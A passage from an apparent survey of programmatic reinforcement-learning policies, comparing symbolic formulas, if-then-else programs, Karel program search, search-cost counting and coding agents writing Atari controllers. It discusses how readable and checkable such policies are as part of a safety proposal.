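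Guo's group used neither a formula-writing network nor a neural teacher. They built a network whose units compute sines, exponentials, logarithms, products and quotients, so the network is itself one very long formula. Each connection has a probability of being switched on. Training uses SAC to raise the return and penalizes the sum of these probabilities, which gradually removes connections. By the end, nearly every probability is 0 or 1, and the remaining connections form a formula of moderate length.

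This needed far fewer episodes than the 2021 method. It used 500 instead of 2 million on the five easiest tasks, and 3,000 instead of 400,000 on Hopper. Its Hopper formulas scored 2,442, compared with 2,613 for SAC and 2,744 for TD3, an improved version of DDPG.

Returns depended heavily on how the researchers removed connections. When they used a standard penalty on weight size instead, the Hopper return fell to 1,546 and the return on BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot, fell from 309 to 7. The available operations were the same, so this loss is a search gap.

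Some of the formulas are a pleasure to read. This one controls the main engine in LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft gently:

```
engine = (0.14 − 2.57·vertical speed) × (0.48 − 0.68·log(0.5·height)) − 1.44
```

The engine fires when the result is above zero. For a craft falling at 0.5 in the game's units (a vertical speed of −0.5), the formula gives −0.08 at height 1 and +1.5 at height 0.2. The engine therefore stays off high up and fires near the ground to slow the fall.

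The formula for Hopper's third motor is another matter. The symbols s1, s6, s13 and s14 are sensor readings:

```
A = exp((10.05·s1 − 1.76·s6 + 1.65) × (0.22·s13 − 1.88·s14 + 1.32))
B = exp((10.05·s1 − 1.76·s6 + 1.48) × (0.22·s13 − 1.88·s14 + 1.32))
torque = 0.83 + (1.12·s1 − 0.47 − 0.1·A·(5.59·s1 − 0.08)) / (0.23 + 0.21·B)
```

Although anyone can calculate the torque from this formula, few people could predict how the torque changes when the robot leans. Guo and colleagues concede that their formulas get harder to interpret as the task gets harder. During training, division returned 0 whenever the denominator was below 0.01, but the printed fraction doesn't show this rule. Any proof about the formulas has to cover the version the robot runs, whether or not that version includes the rule.

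One practical advantage of formulas is that they take little computing power to run. In a second set of experiments, the group trained a network to write a new formula whenever the robot's mass or other physical properties changed. On a two-legged MuJoCo walker, the formula needed about 3,100 arithmetic operations per step, while a comparable neural policy needed 189,000. The time saving was much smaller, with a step of 5,000 simulated robots taking 21 milliseconds instead of 27. This version is also less attractive for safety, because a network writes the formulas and someone would have to check each one.

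### Training many programs together

Qiu and Zhu's if-then-else programs came a year after the 2021 formulas and have the most informative results on MuJoCo itself. In these experiments the controllers are linear. Qiu and Zhu train all the possible structures, up to a fixed depth, as one mixture:

1. Wherever the grammar offers a choice, such as "stop here" or "add another test", the mixture contains both options, with a weight on each.
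2. Training alternates between two updates. One improves the numbers inside the programs while the structure weights stay fixed, and the other improves the structure weights while the numbers stay fixed.
3. When the return stops rising, the algorithm walks down from the top of the program and keeps the option with the largest weight at every choice.
4. Ordinary reinforcement learning then retrains the numbers in the one program that is left.

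The computation needed to run the mixture can grow exponentially with the permitted depth. Sharing calculations between programs reduces this, and in the paper's tests with a depth limit of six, the mixture took only 20 to 60% longer to run than a single program.

Qiu and Zhu train programs without a neural teacher, which lets them measure what distillation loses. On HalfCheetah, the SAC network scored 14,627. A program distilled from that network scored 3,569, while a program in the same language, trained on reward alone, scored 10,773. At least 7,204 of the 11,058 points lost in distillation were therefore search gap. On Hopper, the search gap was at least 1,889 of the 1,988 points lost. On Walker2d, a flat two-legged walker, distillation lost 1,080 points, but the program trained on reward beat the network by 426, so the representation gap there is negative. Qiu and Zhu also tried PROPEL,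 but their own implementation did not significantly improve on plain distillation.

The programs come close to the neural policies except on HalfCheetah, where the best program still scores 3,854 points lower. This experiment doesn't show how much of that gap a better search would close. The number of possible structures is probably not the obstacle, because allowing deeper programs made little difference in the same researchers' maze and pushing tasks.

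The tests in these programs are softer than they look on the page. To keep training smooth, Qiu and Zhu compute "if B then C else E" as

$$\sigma(B)\,C + (1-\sigma(B))\,E$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If B equals 2, the robot gets 88% of C's torque and 12% of E's. If B is 0 it gets half of each. A reader who takes the "if" literally will misjudge what the robot does near the boundary between two branches, and a proof about each branch on its own doesn't automatically cover the blends. The distilled programs used the same soft tests, so the comparison between them is fair.

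One of their smaller experiments trains both a program and a network to drive out of a parking space, using the same deep RL method, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO). Under test conditions that differed from training, the programs succeeded in all 500 episodes and the networks in 83%. The state-machine programs did far worse on Parking, which is much the same problem, so results can vary widely with the kind of program and how it is trained.

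### Evolving programs and tuning their numbers

Genetic programming is the oldest of these approaches. It keeps a population of formulas and makes new ones from the high scorers by swapping parts between them or changing a piece at random. Guo and colleagues write that earlier attempts to use it for control were limited to simple tasks, depended on a known or learned model of the physics, and performed worse than neural policies.

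De Vries, Keemink and van Gerven (2024), in *Discovering Continuous-Time Memory-Based Symbolic Policies using Genetic Programming*, added memory to symbolic policies. Their policies carry internal variables that change over time according to evolved differential equations. For example, a policy that senses only positions could use such a variable to track speed. They found that these policies performed comparably to black-box policies on a variety of control tasks, and had an advantage over evolved formulas without memory on tasks where those fell short. Memory makes the policies harder to read, because a reader has to follow how the hidden variables change as well as the formula for the action.

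A more recent method uses a language model to evolve programs, as FunSearch does, but tunes their constants separately. Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis*, observe that language models write sensible control code but choose poor constants. In their system, the model writes a Python policy and a script replaces every number in it with a placeholder. An optimiser then makes 100 rounds of random changes to the numbers, keeping those that raise the return. The language model had only 7 billion parameters, and the whole search ran on two consumer graphics cards.

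The table gives the returns of the policies found with and without the tuning step. All five tasks run in MuJoCo but differ from HalfCheetah and Ant and have their own scoring.

| Task | Motors | Without tuning | With tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum swing-up | 1 | 533 | 591 |
| Ball in cup | 2 | 575 | 755 |
| Cheetah | 6 | 159 | 252 |
| Quadruped | 12 | 62 | 181 |
| Unitree A1 (a four-legged robot) | 12 | 34 | 153 |

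Tuning the constants raises the return by 11% on the pendulum and multiplies it by 4.5 on the Unitree robot. Both searches produce Python programs, so the whole improvement comes from narrowing the search gap. The improvement grows with the number of motors, as one would expect if programs with good structures were scoring poorly because of bad constants.

The tuned policies are still not strong walkers. The cheetah task is normally scored out of 1,000, and 252 is far below that. But most of the programs contain fewer than 20 numbers, while a linear controller for the quadruped, with 36 inputs and 12 motors, would have 432 weights. A small program of this kind is much easier to check than one of Qiu and Zhu's, and its size may explain part of its low return.

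### What a small gap on these robots can show

Matching SAC on Ant or Hopper is weak evidence of a program's ability, because very simple policies can do well on MuJoCo's walking tasks. In 2018 Horia Mania, Aurelia Guy and Benjamin Recht trained purely linear policies by random search, which changes all the weights at random and moves them towards the changes that scored better. These policies had no hidden layers or if-tests, yet they were competitive with the deep RL methods of the time on these tasks. Antonin Raffin and colleagues later tested open-loop policies, which use no sensors. Each joint follows a fixed oscillation tuned in advance, and this does respectably on several of the robots, although such a policy cannot detect a push or correct for it.

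Walking on flat ground is repetitive, so a steady rhythm is most of what a robot needs. A program can produce that rhythm without a loop, because the simulator runs it at every time step and similar body positions lead to similar torques. If a linear rule or a set of oscillators can do the task, a small return gap for an if-then-else program is weak evidence about how such programs would do on harder kinds of control.

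The scores can also hide differences between methods. Humanoid earns 5 points for each step on which it stays up, for at most 1,000 steps, so a robot that never falls collects 5,000 points regardless of its forward speed. Qiu and Zhu's program scored 5,737 and SAC 5,521. This 4% gap could therefore reflect a large difference in how well the two robots walk. On Swimmer, a snake-like robot in water, the neural policy, the distilled program, the decision tree and the program trained on reward all scored between 334 and 340, so the task can't separate good methods from bad ones.

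Tasks with a destination are harder. Qiu and Zhu tested four of them and measured the final distance to the goal as a fraction of the starting distance, so 0 means reaching the goal and 1 means no progress. The second column shows their usual programs, which use linear controllers. The third shows programs that blend ready-made skills such as "move up" or "jump", and the last shows a neural network that blends the same skills.

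| Task | Linear controllers | Program blending skills | Network blending skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a cross-shaped maze | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Ant with a random goal | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| HalfCheetah with hurdles | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.43 |
| Robot arm pushing an object | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

The linear controllers that run well on open ground barely get Ant moving towards a goal. Networks trained from scratch with TRPO and PPO also failed to reach the goals, so this weakness isn't specific to programs. Success depended on the ready-made skills, each of which is a neural network.

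The hurdles task shows how little may be left for the program to do. One successful program has no if-tests and doesn't use its inputs. At every step it applies 95% of the "run forward" network and 5% of the "jump" network, whether or not there is a hurdle ahead. A person can read that program in seconds but learn almost nothing about how the robot clears a hurdle. This is a weakness for the safety proposal, because the networks control the legs and people can't check them by reading the program.

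The last table compares the return of each policy that contains no neural skills with that of a network from the same experiments. The percentage is the return gap divided by the absolute value of the network's return, and a negative value means the program did better. The MuJoCo rows come from Qiu and Zhu, who averaged three runs and gave no measure of spread, so differences of a few per cent may be luck. Humanoid appears twice because they tested each policy with and without its usual random variation in actions, and the winner differs between the two tests. The PyBullet row shows the result for the formula from Guo and colleagues, who took the best of three runs.

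| Task | Simulator | Program return | Neural return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | MuJoCo | 10,773 | 14,627 (SAC) | 26% |
| Ant | MuJoCo | 5,680 | 5,786 (SAC) | 2% |
| Hopper | MuJoCo | 3,535 | 3,634 (SAC) | 3% |
| Walker2d | MuJoCo | 5,178 | 4,752 (SAC) | −9% |
| Humanoid, no random variation | MuJoCo | 5,737 | 5,521 (SAC) | −4% |
| Humanoid, with random variation | MuJoCo | 5,207 | 5,488 (SAC) | 5% |
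| Swimmer | MuJoCo | 340 | 335 (TRPO) | −1% |
| Reacher (an arm reaching for a point) | MuJoCo | −5.05 | −5.01 (TRPO) | 1% |
| Hopper | PyBullet | 2,442 | 2,613 (SAC) | 7% |

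## Searching for programs in Karel, and how the cost grows

On MuJoCo, much of the difficulty came from the numbers inside a program. Karel programs contain almost none. They consist of actions, yes-or-no tests and loops, so a search mainly has to find the right structure. Karel is also useful for studying how many programs a search has to try, because several research groups have used the same ten Karel tasks and reported that count.

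### Five actions and five tests

A Karel program can use five actions: move forward, turn left, turn right, pick up a marker and put one down. It can also use five tests. Three check whether the cell ahead, to the left or to the right is free of walls, and two check whether the robot's cell has a marker or has none. Programs combine these actions and tests with if, if-else, while, and a repeat loop that runs up to 19 times. Karel has no variables, so a program's only memory is its current position in the code.

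DoorKey is one of the harder tasks. The map has two rooms with a closed door between them. Picking up a marker in the left room opens the door and earns 0.5, and putting a marker on the goal in the right room earns another 0.5. GPT-4 wrote this attempt for Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search*:

```
while no marker here:
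    if front is clear: move
    else: turn left
pick up marker
turn left
while no marker here:
    if front is clear: move
    else: turn left
put down marker
```

The program correctly has one stage for each room, but it navigates poorly. A robot that walks straight and turns left at every wall ends up circling the edge of the room, so it usually misses a key in the middle. Search can repair this sort of fault by editing the code. In Karel's notation the program is 41 symbols long, close to the limit of about 45 in most of these experiments.

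### Returns on ten tasks

The LEAPS developers introduced six tasks in 2021. Two years later the developers of a follow-up method, HPRL, added four harder ones (the last four rows of the table below). The methods differ mainly in what they search over:

- LEAPS trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses each program into a list of numbers and expands it again. Programs that behave alike get similar lists, and LEAPS searches over the lists instead of the code.
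- HPRL uses the same lists, but trains a second network to pick several programs and run them in sequence.
- HIPO, from Lin, Lee and colleagues, in *Hierarchical Programmatic Option Framework*, finds a small set of programs and trains a network to choose which one runs next.
- Hill climbing edits the code directly. Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis (2024), in *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies*, make 250 variants of the current program by replacing random pieces with random code, and move to a variant that scores better. If none does, they start again from a new random program.

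The deep RL policy is a PPO network that receives the whole grid. The hill-climbing returns come from Carvalho's group, and the other returns come from Lin's group.

| Task | Goal | Deep RL | LEAPS | HPRL | HIPO | Hill climbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | reach a marker on a staircase | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Maze | reach a marker in a maze | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
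| FourCorners | put a marker in each corner | 0.29 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TopOff | add a marker to each one in a row | 0.32 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Harvester | pick up a marker from every cell | 0.90 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CleanHouse | collect ten markers from many rooms | 0.00 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DoorKey | fetch the key, then reach the goal | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
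| OneStroke | visit every cell exactly once | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| Seeder | put one marker in every cell | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Snake | reach 20 markers while a tail grows | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.65 |

Hill climbing matches or beats the network on nine tasks. On Snake, the network is ahead by 0.02, much less than the standard deviation of its five runs (0.17). So the return gap on these tasks is negative or close to zero. But this network is not a strong baseline, since the plain network that Rajabpour's group trained on the robot's local view solved both FourCorners and TopOff.

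As of 2023, LEAPS and HPRL were both well behind the network on OneStroke, Seeder and Snake. Hill climbing later scored 1.00 on Seeder with the same language and size limits as LEAPS, so LEAPS's entire shortfall on that task was a search gap rather than a limit of the language.

Carvalho et al. investigated why the autoencoder didn't make search easier, as intended. They found that an ordinary edit to a program's code preserves its behaviour about as well as a small step in the learned space does. They also ran hill climbing in both spaces from 10,000 random starting points, and it was more likely to get stuck in the learned one. For DoorKey, they confirmed that the learned space contains programs scoring above 0.5, which LEAPS had not found.

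Lin and colleagues say the four harder tasks need programs of 45 to 120 symbols. That can't be right for all of them, since hill climbing solved Seeder with a program of at most 45 symbols and Liu's group solved DoorKey with one of at most 44. The best program for a task may be quite short and still be very hard to find.

Snake is harder to diagnose. The robot could play perfectly by following a fixed loop through all 36 cells forever, since its tail grows to only about 20 cells and it would never run into it. If a program for such a loop fits within 45 symbols, the missing 0.35 is search gap. If it doesn't, some of the loss comes from the size limit, and more searching under that limit wouldn't recover it.

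### Tasks that take thousands of steps

The six original tasks take fewer than 200 steps, and the four harder ones take up to about 500. Lin's group built five tasks that take more than 3,000 steps. Inf-DoorKey has four rooms instead of two, and in Inf-Harvester new markers keep appearing until the robot has collected nearly 400. In Farmer, the robot has to switch between placing and collecting markers.

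| Task | Deep RL | Hill climbing | HIPO | HIPO's programs in random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeSaw | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Up-N-Down | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| Farmer | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| Inf-DoorKey | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| Inf-Harvester | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.15 |

The network and the single program both do badly on the first four tasks. Hill climbing does best on Inf-Harvester, where the robot mostly needs to repeat one sweeping routine for long enough. It does much worse where the robot has to switch between different jobs. Its return falls from 0.84 on DoorKey to 0.14 on Inf-DoorKey.

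HIPO handles the switching best, but it isn't a fully programmatic policy, because a neural network decides which program runs next. The last column shows how much depends on that network. When the same programs run in random order, the return on SeeSaw drops from 0.53 to 0.01. Someone who reads all of HIPO's programs for SeeSaw has therefore read only the parts that achieve almost nothing on their own. To help with this, Lin's group extract a state machine from the network, a diagram of which program tends to follow which, but it is a surrogate, and the network still makes the choices.

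### How many programs each search tried

Most of these papers show the amount of search only as curves, but *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (Krishnan, Potts and colleagues, 2026) reports how many different programs LEAPS tried on each of the six original tasks. Returns here run from 0 to 1.1.

| Task | Programs LEAPS tried | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 295 | 0.97 |
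| StairClimber | 298 | 0.74 |
| CleanHouse | 3,627 | 0.16 |
| FourCorners | 9,872 | 0.35 |
| Harvester | 11,708 | 0.61 |
| TopOff | 30,278 | 0.80 |

The number of programs searched rises about a hundredfold from Maze to TopOff. Not all of these counts show how many programs it takes to solve a task, because LEAPS stops when its returns stop improving. On CleanHouse it stopped after 3,627 programs with a return of 0.16, and we can't tell from that figure how many more it would have needed.

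The other methods' costs are rougher, and they don't all count the same thing.

| Method | Easier tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| HPRL | 50,000 training steps allowed (Maze, StairClimber) | 5 million allowed (all four harder tasks) |
| Hill climbing | six original tasks solved within 1 million programs | DoorKey averages 0.84 after 1 million |
| LLM-GS | a few dozen programs (FourCorners, TopOff) | about 500,000 programs (DoorKey) |
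| HIPO | – | comparison runs to about 10 million (Farmer, Inf-Harvester) |

In LLM-GS, the method from Liu and colleagues, GPT-4 writes the starting programs and hill climbing improves them. The method solved all six original tasks and ended the search ahead of plain hill climbing on all ten tasks except Harvester and CleanHouse. The amount of search it needs rises more than ten-thousandfold from the easiest tasks to DoorKey, partly because GPT-4 had already solved the easiest ones before any search began. HPRL's figures are training lengths that Liu's group set in advance, so they reflect how much training the researchers expected a task to need, and even 5 million steps don't guarantee success.

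These comparisons are between different tasks. Measuring how search effort grows would require taking one task, gradually lengthening the program it needs, and recording the effort to find the program at each length. The step from DoorKey to Inf-DoorKey is the closest example here, but it gives only two points. The measurements therefore support the claim that harder tasks can take thousands of times more search effort, but they don't support any particular growth curve.

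### Counting the possibilities

The growth curve that people usually quote comes from counting. Take a toy language with $t$ terminals (inputs and constants) and $b$ binary operators, such as "plus" or "and", each of which joins two expressions. An expression of depth at most $d$ is either a terminal, or an operator with an expression of depth at most $d-1$ on each side. The number of expressions is therefore

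$$N(d) = t + b\,N(d-1)^2, \qquad N(0) = t$$

With 10 terminals and 3 operators, the count goes like this:

| Depth | Expressions | Time to try them all at 1,000 a second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | instant |
| 1 | 310 | under a second |
| 2 | 288,310 | 5 minutes |
| 3 | about 2.5 × 10¹¹ | 8 years |

Each extra level of depth roughly squares the number of programs, so depth 4 has about 2 × 10²³. Faster computers hardly help, because a machine a million times faster would finish depth 3 in about four minutes but still need about six million years for depth 4.

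Depth makes the growth look a little worse than it is, because one more level can double the length of the program. The number of expressions with exactly $n$ operators is

$$C_n\, b^n\, t^{n+1}$$

where $C_n$, the Catalan number, counts the ways of arranging the brackets. For $n$ from 0 to 3 this gives 10, 300, 18,000 and 1,350,000. As $n$ grows, each further operator multiplies the count by nearly $4bt$, which is 120 here. That is ordinary exponential growth in length, and it is still hopeless for a program of any size.

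The same exercise works for Karel. GPT-4's DoorKey program has four tests and seven actions. Each test could be any of ten (the five tests, plain or negated) and each action any of five, so there are

$$10^4 \times 5^7 \approx 781 \text{ million}$$

programs of exactly that shape, and there are a great many other shapes. Yet LLM-GS found a solution after trying about half a million programs in total.

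The count is much larger than the measured search effort for three reasons. Many programs are equivalent. For example, "not marker present" is the same test as "no marker present", and turning left then right does nothing. A task also usually has many solutions, and a search can stop at the first. Most importantly, hill climbing keeps what already works in a program and changes the rest, rather than sampling blindly. The exponential count is the number of programs an exhaustive search would try. None of these methods searches exhaustively, so the count can't predict how much searching they will do. It does show why they depend so heavily on guidance, since the number of programs they must try rises towards the exhaustive count when the guidance runs out.

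Each program also has to run, usually many times. The total cost in environment steps is

$$\text{programs tried} \times \text{episodes per program} \times \text{steps per episode}$$

Carvalho and colleagues allowed a million programs and ran each from 16 starting positions, for a total of 16 million episodes. At 200 steps each, that is up to 3.2 billion steps. Liu's group used 32 starting positions, so a million programs on a 500-step task could take 16 billion steps. A simulated grid world can run at that scale because each step takes so little computation. A physical robot taking one step a second would need about a century for 3.2 billion steps.

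All three factors tend to rise on harder tasks. The program may be longer, so there are more candidates to search. Episodes last longer, and if luck plays a larger part, each program needs more episodes to give a reliable average return.

### When the reward gives no direction

Hill climbing works only if some of the edited programs score better than the current one. Such edits are easy to find in Harvester, because each of the map's 36 markers is worth 1/36, so an edit that helps the robot collect one more marker raises the return. In DoorKey, an episode returns only 0, 0.5 or 1. Once a program reliably fetches the key, an edit that takes the robot closer to the goal doesn't raise the return unless the robot reaches it.

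Suppose a program needs three particular changes, and a random edit has a 1 in 100 chance of making any given one. If each change raises the return, the search can find them one at a time, in about 300 tries. If the return rises only when all three are present, they have to arrive together, which takes about

$$100^3 = 1{,}000{,}000$$

tries. The program and the language are the same in both cases, and the difference comes entirely from the reward. With no intermediate reward, hill climbing is back to something like the blind search that the counting formula describes.

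LEAPS and HPRL both scored 0.50 on DoorKey, which is the reward for fetching the key without reaching the goal. Liu's group tried different numbers of edited programs per step. The best fixed setting was 32 for CleanHouse, where each marker adds to the reward, but DoorKey needed 2,048. When useful edits are rare, a search has to try more edits before stopping. LLM-GS therefore starts with 32 and gradually increases to 2,048.

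Averaging over starting positions restores a little guidance for hill climbing. If an edited program reaches the goal from just one of 16 starts, its average on DoorKey rises from 0.50 to 0.53, and hill climbing can build on that. This probably helped hill climbing average 0.84, although Carvalho's group attribute the result to the space of programs being easier to search. Even so, only a small fraction of climbs got past 0.5 on DoorKey in their test with 10,000 starting programs.

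A sparse reward alone doesn't make a task hard. Maze returns 1 for reaching the marker and 0 otherwise, yet LEAPS nearly solved it in a search of 295 programs. A short rule such as "follow the wall" works there, so random search finds useful code fairly quickly. DoorKey is hard because its reward is sparse and the code that would earn more reward is several edits away from the current program.

### How large the best program needs to be

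If the number of programs grows exponentially with length, it matters a lot how long a good program has to be. *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Shabadi, Fijalkow and Matricon, 2024) proves one of the few results on this, for a type of grid world that differs from Karel. The environment is deterministic, and its map is a square divided into polygonal regions. In each region the agent may move only in certain directions, such as up and right, and it has to reach a target region in as few moves as possible.

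The programs consist of loops that run until the agent reaches a particular edge. Each loop contains instructions of the form "from this edge, go to that one, as near as possible to this corner; if you can't, go to this other edge". In one example the agent has to spiral inwards through five regions. A list of every move would get longer with each turn of the spiral, but an 11-line program with a loop covers all the turns.

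Their algorithm builds such a program in two stages:

1. It works backwards from the target. It finds the stretches of edge from which one move reaches the target, then the stretches from which one move reaches those, until it gets to the starting point. This gives a shortest path.
2. It follows the path forwards and begins a new loop whenever the path reaches an edge for the first time. If the path crosses the same pair of edges again, the algorithm merges the two crossings into one instruction.

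For a map with $R$ regions there are at most $R^2$ edges, and so at most $R^2$ loops. By the time the program gets to loop number $m$, the path has met only $m$ edges, and each needs at most 12 instructions. Adding up the loops gives

$$\sum_{m=1}^{R^2} 12m \approx 6R^4$$

so an optimal program never needs more than a fixed multiple of $R^4$ instructions. The size grows as a polynomial, which is far slower than exponentially. The bound is also loose. For the five-region spiral it allows 3,900 instructions, and the program needs 11 lines.

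On maps that Shabadi and colleagues generated, program size grew almost in proportion to map size, which is much slower than growth with the fourth power. But in every example they list, the program is larger than the map. For a map with 668 regions, the program takes up 707 kilobytes and the map takes up 669. The program is correct and optimal, but it is too long for anyone to check by reading.

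The theorem gives an upper bound on the program size needed, so much smaller programs may also be enough. The researchers ask whether accepting a slightly longer route would allow a much shorter program. The theorem counts each instruction as taking constant space, although the coordinates in it can need more and more digits. It covers two-dimensional maps without randomness. In three dimensions, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the target is reachable.

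The theorem also doesn't address how much computation the search takes. The algorithm receives the complete map and calculates a route, while a reinforcement learning agent has to find out what works by trying. Even if a good program has only polynomial length, the number of possible programs grows exponentially with that length. The paper leaves open how to learn such programs and how to verify them.

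Another difference from Karel has the opposite effect. Each of these programs solves a single map, so it has to contain much of that map's detail. A wall-following program is the same few lines for every maze with connected walls. Requiring a program to handle many situations can make it shorter, because it can't rely on the details of any one of them.

### What makes the search cheaper

The simplest way to reduce the computation is to search a smaller language, as a sketch does. Suppose an expert on the toy language above knows that only 4 of the 10 terminals and 1 of the 3 operators matter. The number of expressions of depth 3 falls from 250 billion to 163,220, and a computer can try them all in under three minutes. But if the expert is wrong about one of the discarded terminals, the best program may no longer be in the language. The search then finishes quickly but finds a worse program,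 so the developer has reduced the search gap by increasing the representation gap. The limit of 45 symbols in Karel could exclude the best program in the same way.

A neural teacher helps guide the search even when the reward is sparse, because a half-correct program matches more of the teacher's actions than a useless one does. However, this requires training a network that is good enough to copy. In Karel, the deep RL network from the ten-task comparison would be a useless teacher for CleanHouse, where it scored 0.00 and hill climbing without a teacher scored 1.00.

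Qiu and Zhu also avoided discrete search, by training a smooth mixture of programs. In *Synthesizing Programmatic Policy for Generalization within Task Domain*, Wu, Shen and colleagues extend that method so one policy can handle a family of tasks, such as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with different numbers of discs. They replace the tests in the if-statements with recurrent neural networks that carry information from one attempt to the next. After training on one to four discs, their policy solved the seven-disc puzzle in 151 moves, compared with 258 for the version with ordinary readable tests and 250 for a plain PPO network with the same training.

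The version with readable tests did no better than the plain network, so the advantage appeared only with the recurrent tests, which people can't read. The resulting policy still has the outline of a program, "if B then C else E". But a reader who doesn't know what makes B true doesn't know when the agent will do C, which is a serious drawback for the safety proposal.

Reusable subprograms reduce the search by shortening the program that remains to be found. With ten subprograms added as terminals, the toy language has about 4.5 million expressions of depth 2. If the subprograms are well chosen, one of these expressions may do what would otherwise have required a search through 250 billion expressions of depth 3. Badly chosen subprograms only add more terminals to try.

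HIPO's results on Inf-DoorKey show how much the choice of programs matters. When Lin's group chose programs only for how well each scored alone, the resulting policy scored 0.11. When they also required the programs to differ from each other, it scored 0.36. Choosing programs that worked well in sequence with those already chosen, without requiring them to differ, gave 0.57, and doing both gave 0.66. Finding a good library takes a lot of computation, because HIPO runs ten searches for each of its three to five programs. The method also needs a neural network to decide which program comes next.

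A model can learn from existing programs which new ones are worth trying. Krishnan and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 50,000 Karel programs and used it to generate new ones. Their method tried between 28 and 63 programs per task, compared with between 295 and 30,278 for LEAPS, and matched or beat LEAPS on every task except TopOff. These counts exclude the training data. This kind of transformer learns from examples labelled with the return they earned, so the 50,000 programs probably had to be run too. For a single task, that would mean more program runs than LEAPS needed. The method could reduce the total only if the same training serves many tasks.

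General-purpose language models have already had that training. Liu's group gave GPT-4 a plain English description of each task, along with the robot's actions and tests. GPT-4 was unfamiliar with Karel's notation, so only 30% of the programs it wrote directly in Karel for Snake would run. When the group had it write restricted Python first and then converted that to Karel, 99% ran.

Before any search, the best program in each small batch averaged 0.95 or higher on five of the six original tasks and 0.29 on the sixth, CleanHouse. On the harder tasks, GPT-4 averaged 0.90 on Seeder, 0.83 on OneStroke and 0.63 on DoorKey, but only 0.09 on Snake. A program that doesn't score well can still be a good starting point. The DoorKey attempt at the top of this section already has its two stages in the right order, and search had to fix how the robot moves around each room. On CleanHouse, by contrast,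 GPT-4's head start disappeared once hill climbing was under way.

The language model may have memorised answers to the tasks. The researchers point out that GPT-4's training data ended in December 2023, before anyone had published optimal programs for the four harder tasks. When they asked it to list the Karel benchmark's tasks, only its description of a maze resembled a real one. The most convincing check used two tasks that the researchers had just invented, on which LLM-GS also beat plain hill climbing.

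GPT-4 was much less useful for improving its own programs. The researchers gave it five rounds on DoorKey, with 32 programs in each and various kinds of feedback, including a step-by-step record of what the robot did. The gains stopped within two rounds, while hill climbing went on to solve the task. Because the test used a model from April 2024 and only five rounds, it is weak evidence about current coding agents, which can run and revise a program many times. *InnateCoder* instead has a language model write complete programs for tasks such as TopOff and Maze, then reuses pieces of them.

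Using a language model suits the safety proposal better than several of the other shortcuts, because the final policy in LLM-GS is an ordinary Karel program with no neural parts, and the Karel language is as large as before. However, someone must be able to describe the task in words. Liu's group expect this to be a serious limit for low-level control, such as setting the torque of a robot's motors, because people usually can't explain how to do that.

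## Code written by language models for Atari and MuJoCo

GPT-4 wrote useful first drafts of Karel programs in 2024, but when Liu's group asked it to improve them it stalled within two rounds, and hill climbing had to finish the job. Newer systems let the language model do the whole search. A *coding agent*, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, is a language model that can create files, run programs and read the results. To write a policy, it works in a loop:

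1. It tries out the available actions and records what the environment returns.
2. It writes a controller and runs it for one or more episodes.
3. It reads the score, together with logs or video of the play, and looks for the cause of the failures.
4. It edits the code, runs it again and keeps the best version so far.

This is hill climbing with informed edits instead of random ones. The agents also write ordinary Python, which can contain a neural network. The best Python program is therefore at least as good as any network, so the representation gap can't be positive. To keep the programs readable, researchers usually forbid the agents to train or load a network, and any positive representation gap then comes from that rule.

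### From 387 to 864 in Breakout

*Learning Beyond Gradients* (Jiayi Weng, 2026), a blog post with public code and logs, gives the most detailed record of such a loop. Weng wanted players that needed little compute for testing game software, and asked Codex, running GPT-5.4, to write them without neural networks. Codex wrote a mediocre program when asked only to solve Breakout, but did much better when asked to maintain the whole loop, including the records and replays.

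In Breakout, a paddle at the bottom of the screen bounces a ball into a wall of bricks. Clearing the wall is worth 432 points, and the game has two walls, so a perfect score is 864. The agent found the paddle and ball by their colours on the screen, then used those positions to work out which of the console's 128 bytes of memory store them. Its first controller moved the paddle to the predicted landing point of the ball, plus a small offset, and scored 99. Without the offset it scored 387. Three more changes took it to the maximum:

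| Score | Problem | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 387 → 507 | The ball repeats the same path without hitting more bricks | After a long time without reward, aim slightly off-centre |
| 507 → 839 | The program aims six steps ahead of a fast, low ball, and the paddle overshoots | Aim three steps ahead |
| 839 → 864 | Aiming off-centre pulls the paddle away from the ball near the end of the game | After 432 points, reduce the shift as the ball gets close, and correct for a two-pixel drift of the paddle |

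The first of these changes looks roughly like this in simplified code:

```
if at least 1,024 steps since the last reward:
    shift = +12, −12, +6 or −6 pixels, changing every 256 steps
else:
    shift = 0
target = predicted landing point + shift
```

A score of 387 isn't enough to tell whether the paddle is missing the ball or returning it to the same empty spot. The agent found the reason for the score by looking at the video and the last few dozen steps of the log. In Karel's DoorKey task, hill climbing got stuck because the reward didn't show which changes to the program would help, but a replay can show this even when the reward doesn't change.

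The final program scored 864 in all three test episodes. A version that reads only the screen also reached 864, after seven episodes and 14,504 steps. Weng points out that the agent reused a controller it had already developed with access to the console's memory, so these counts don't measure how many episodes and steps it would need to learn Breakout from the screen.

### 342 runs on 57 Atari games

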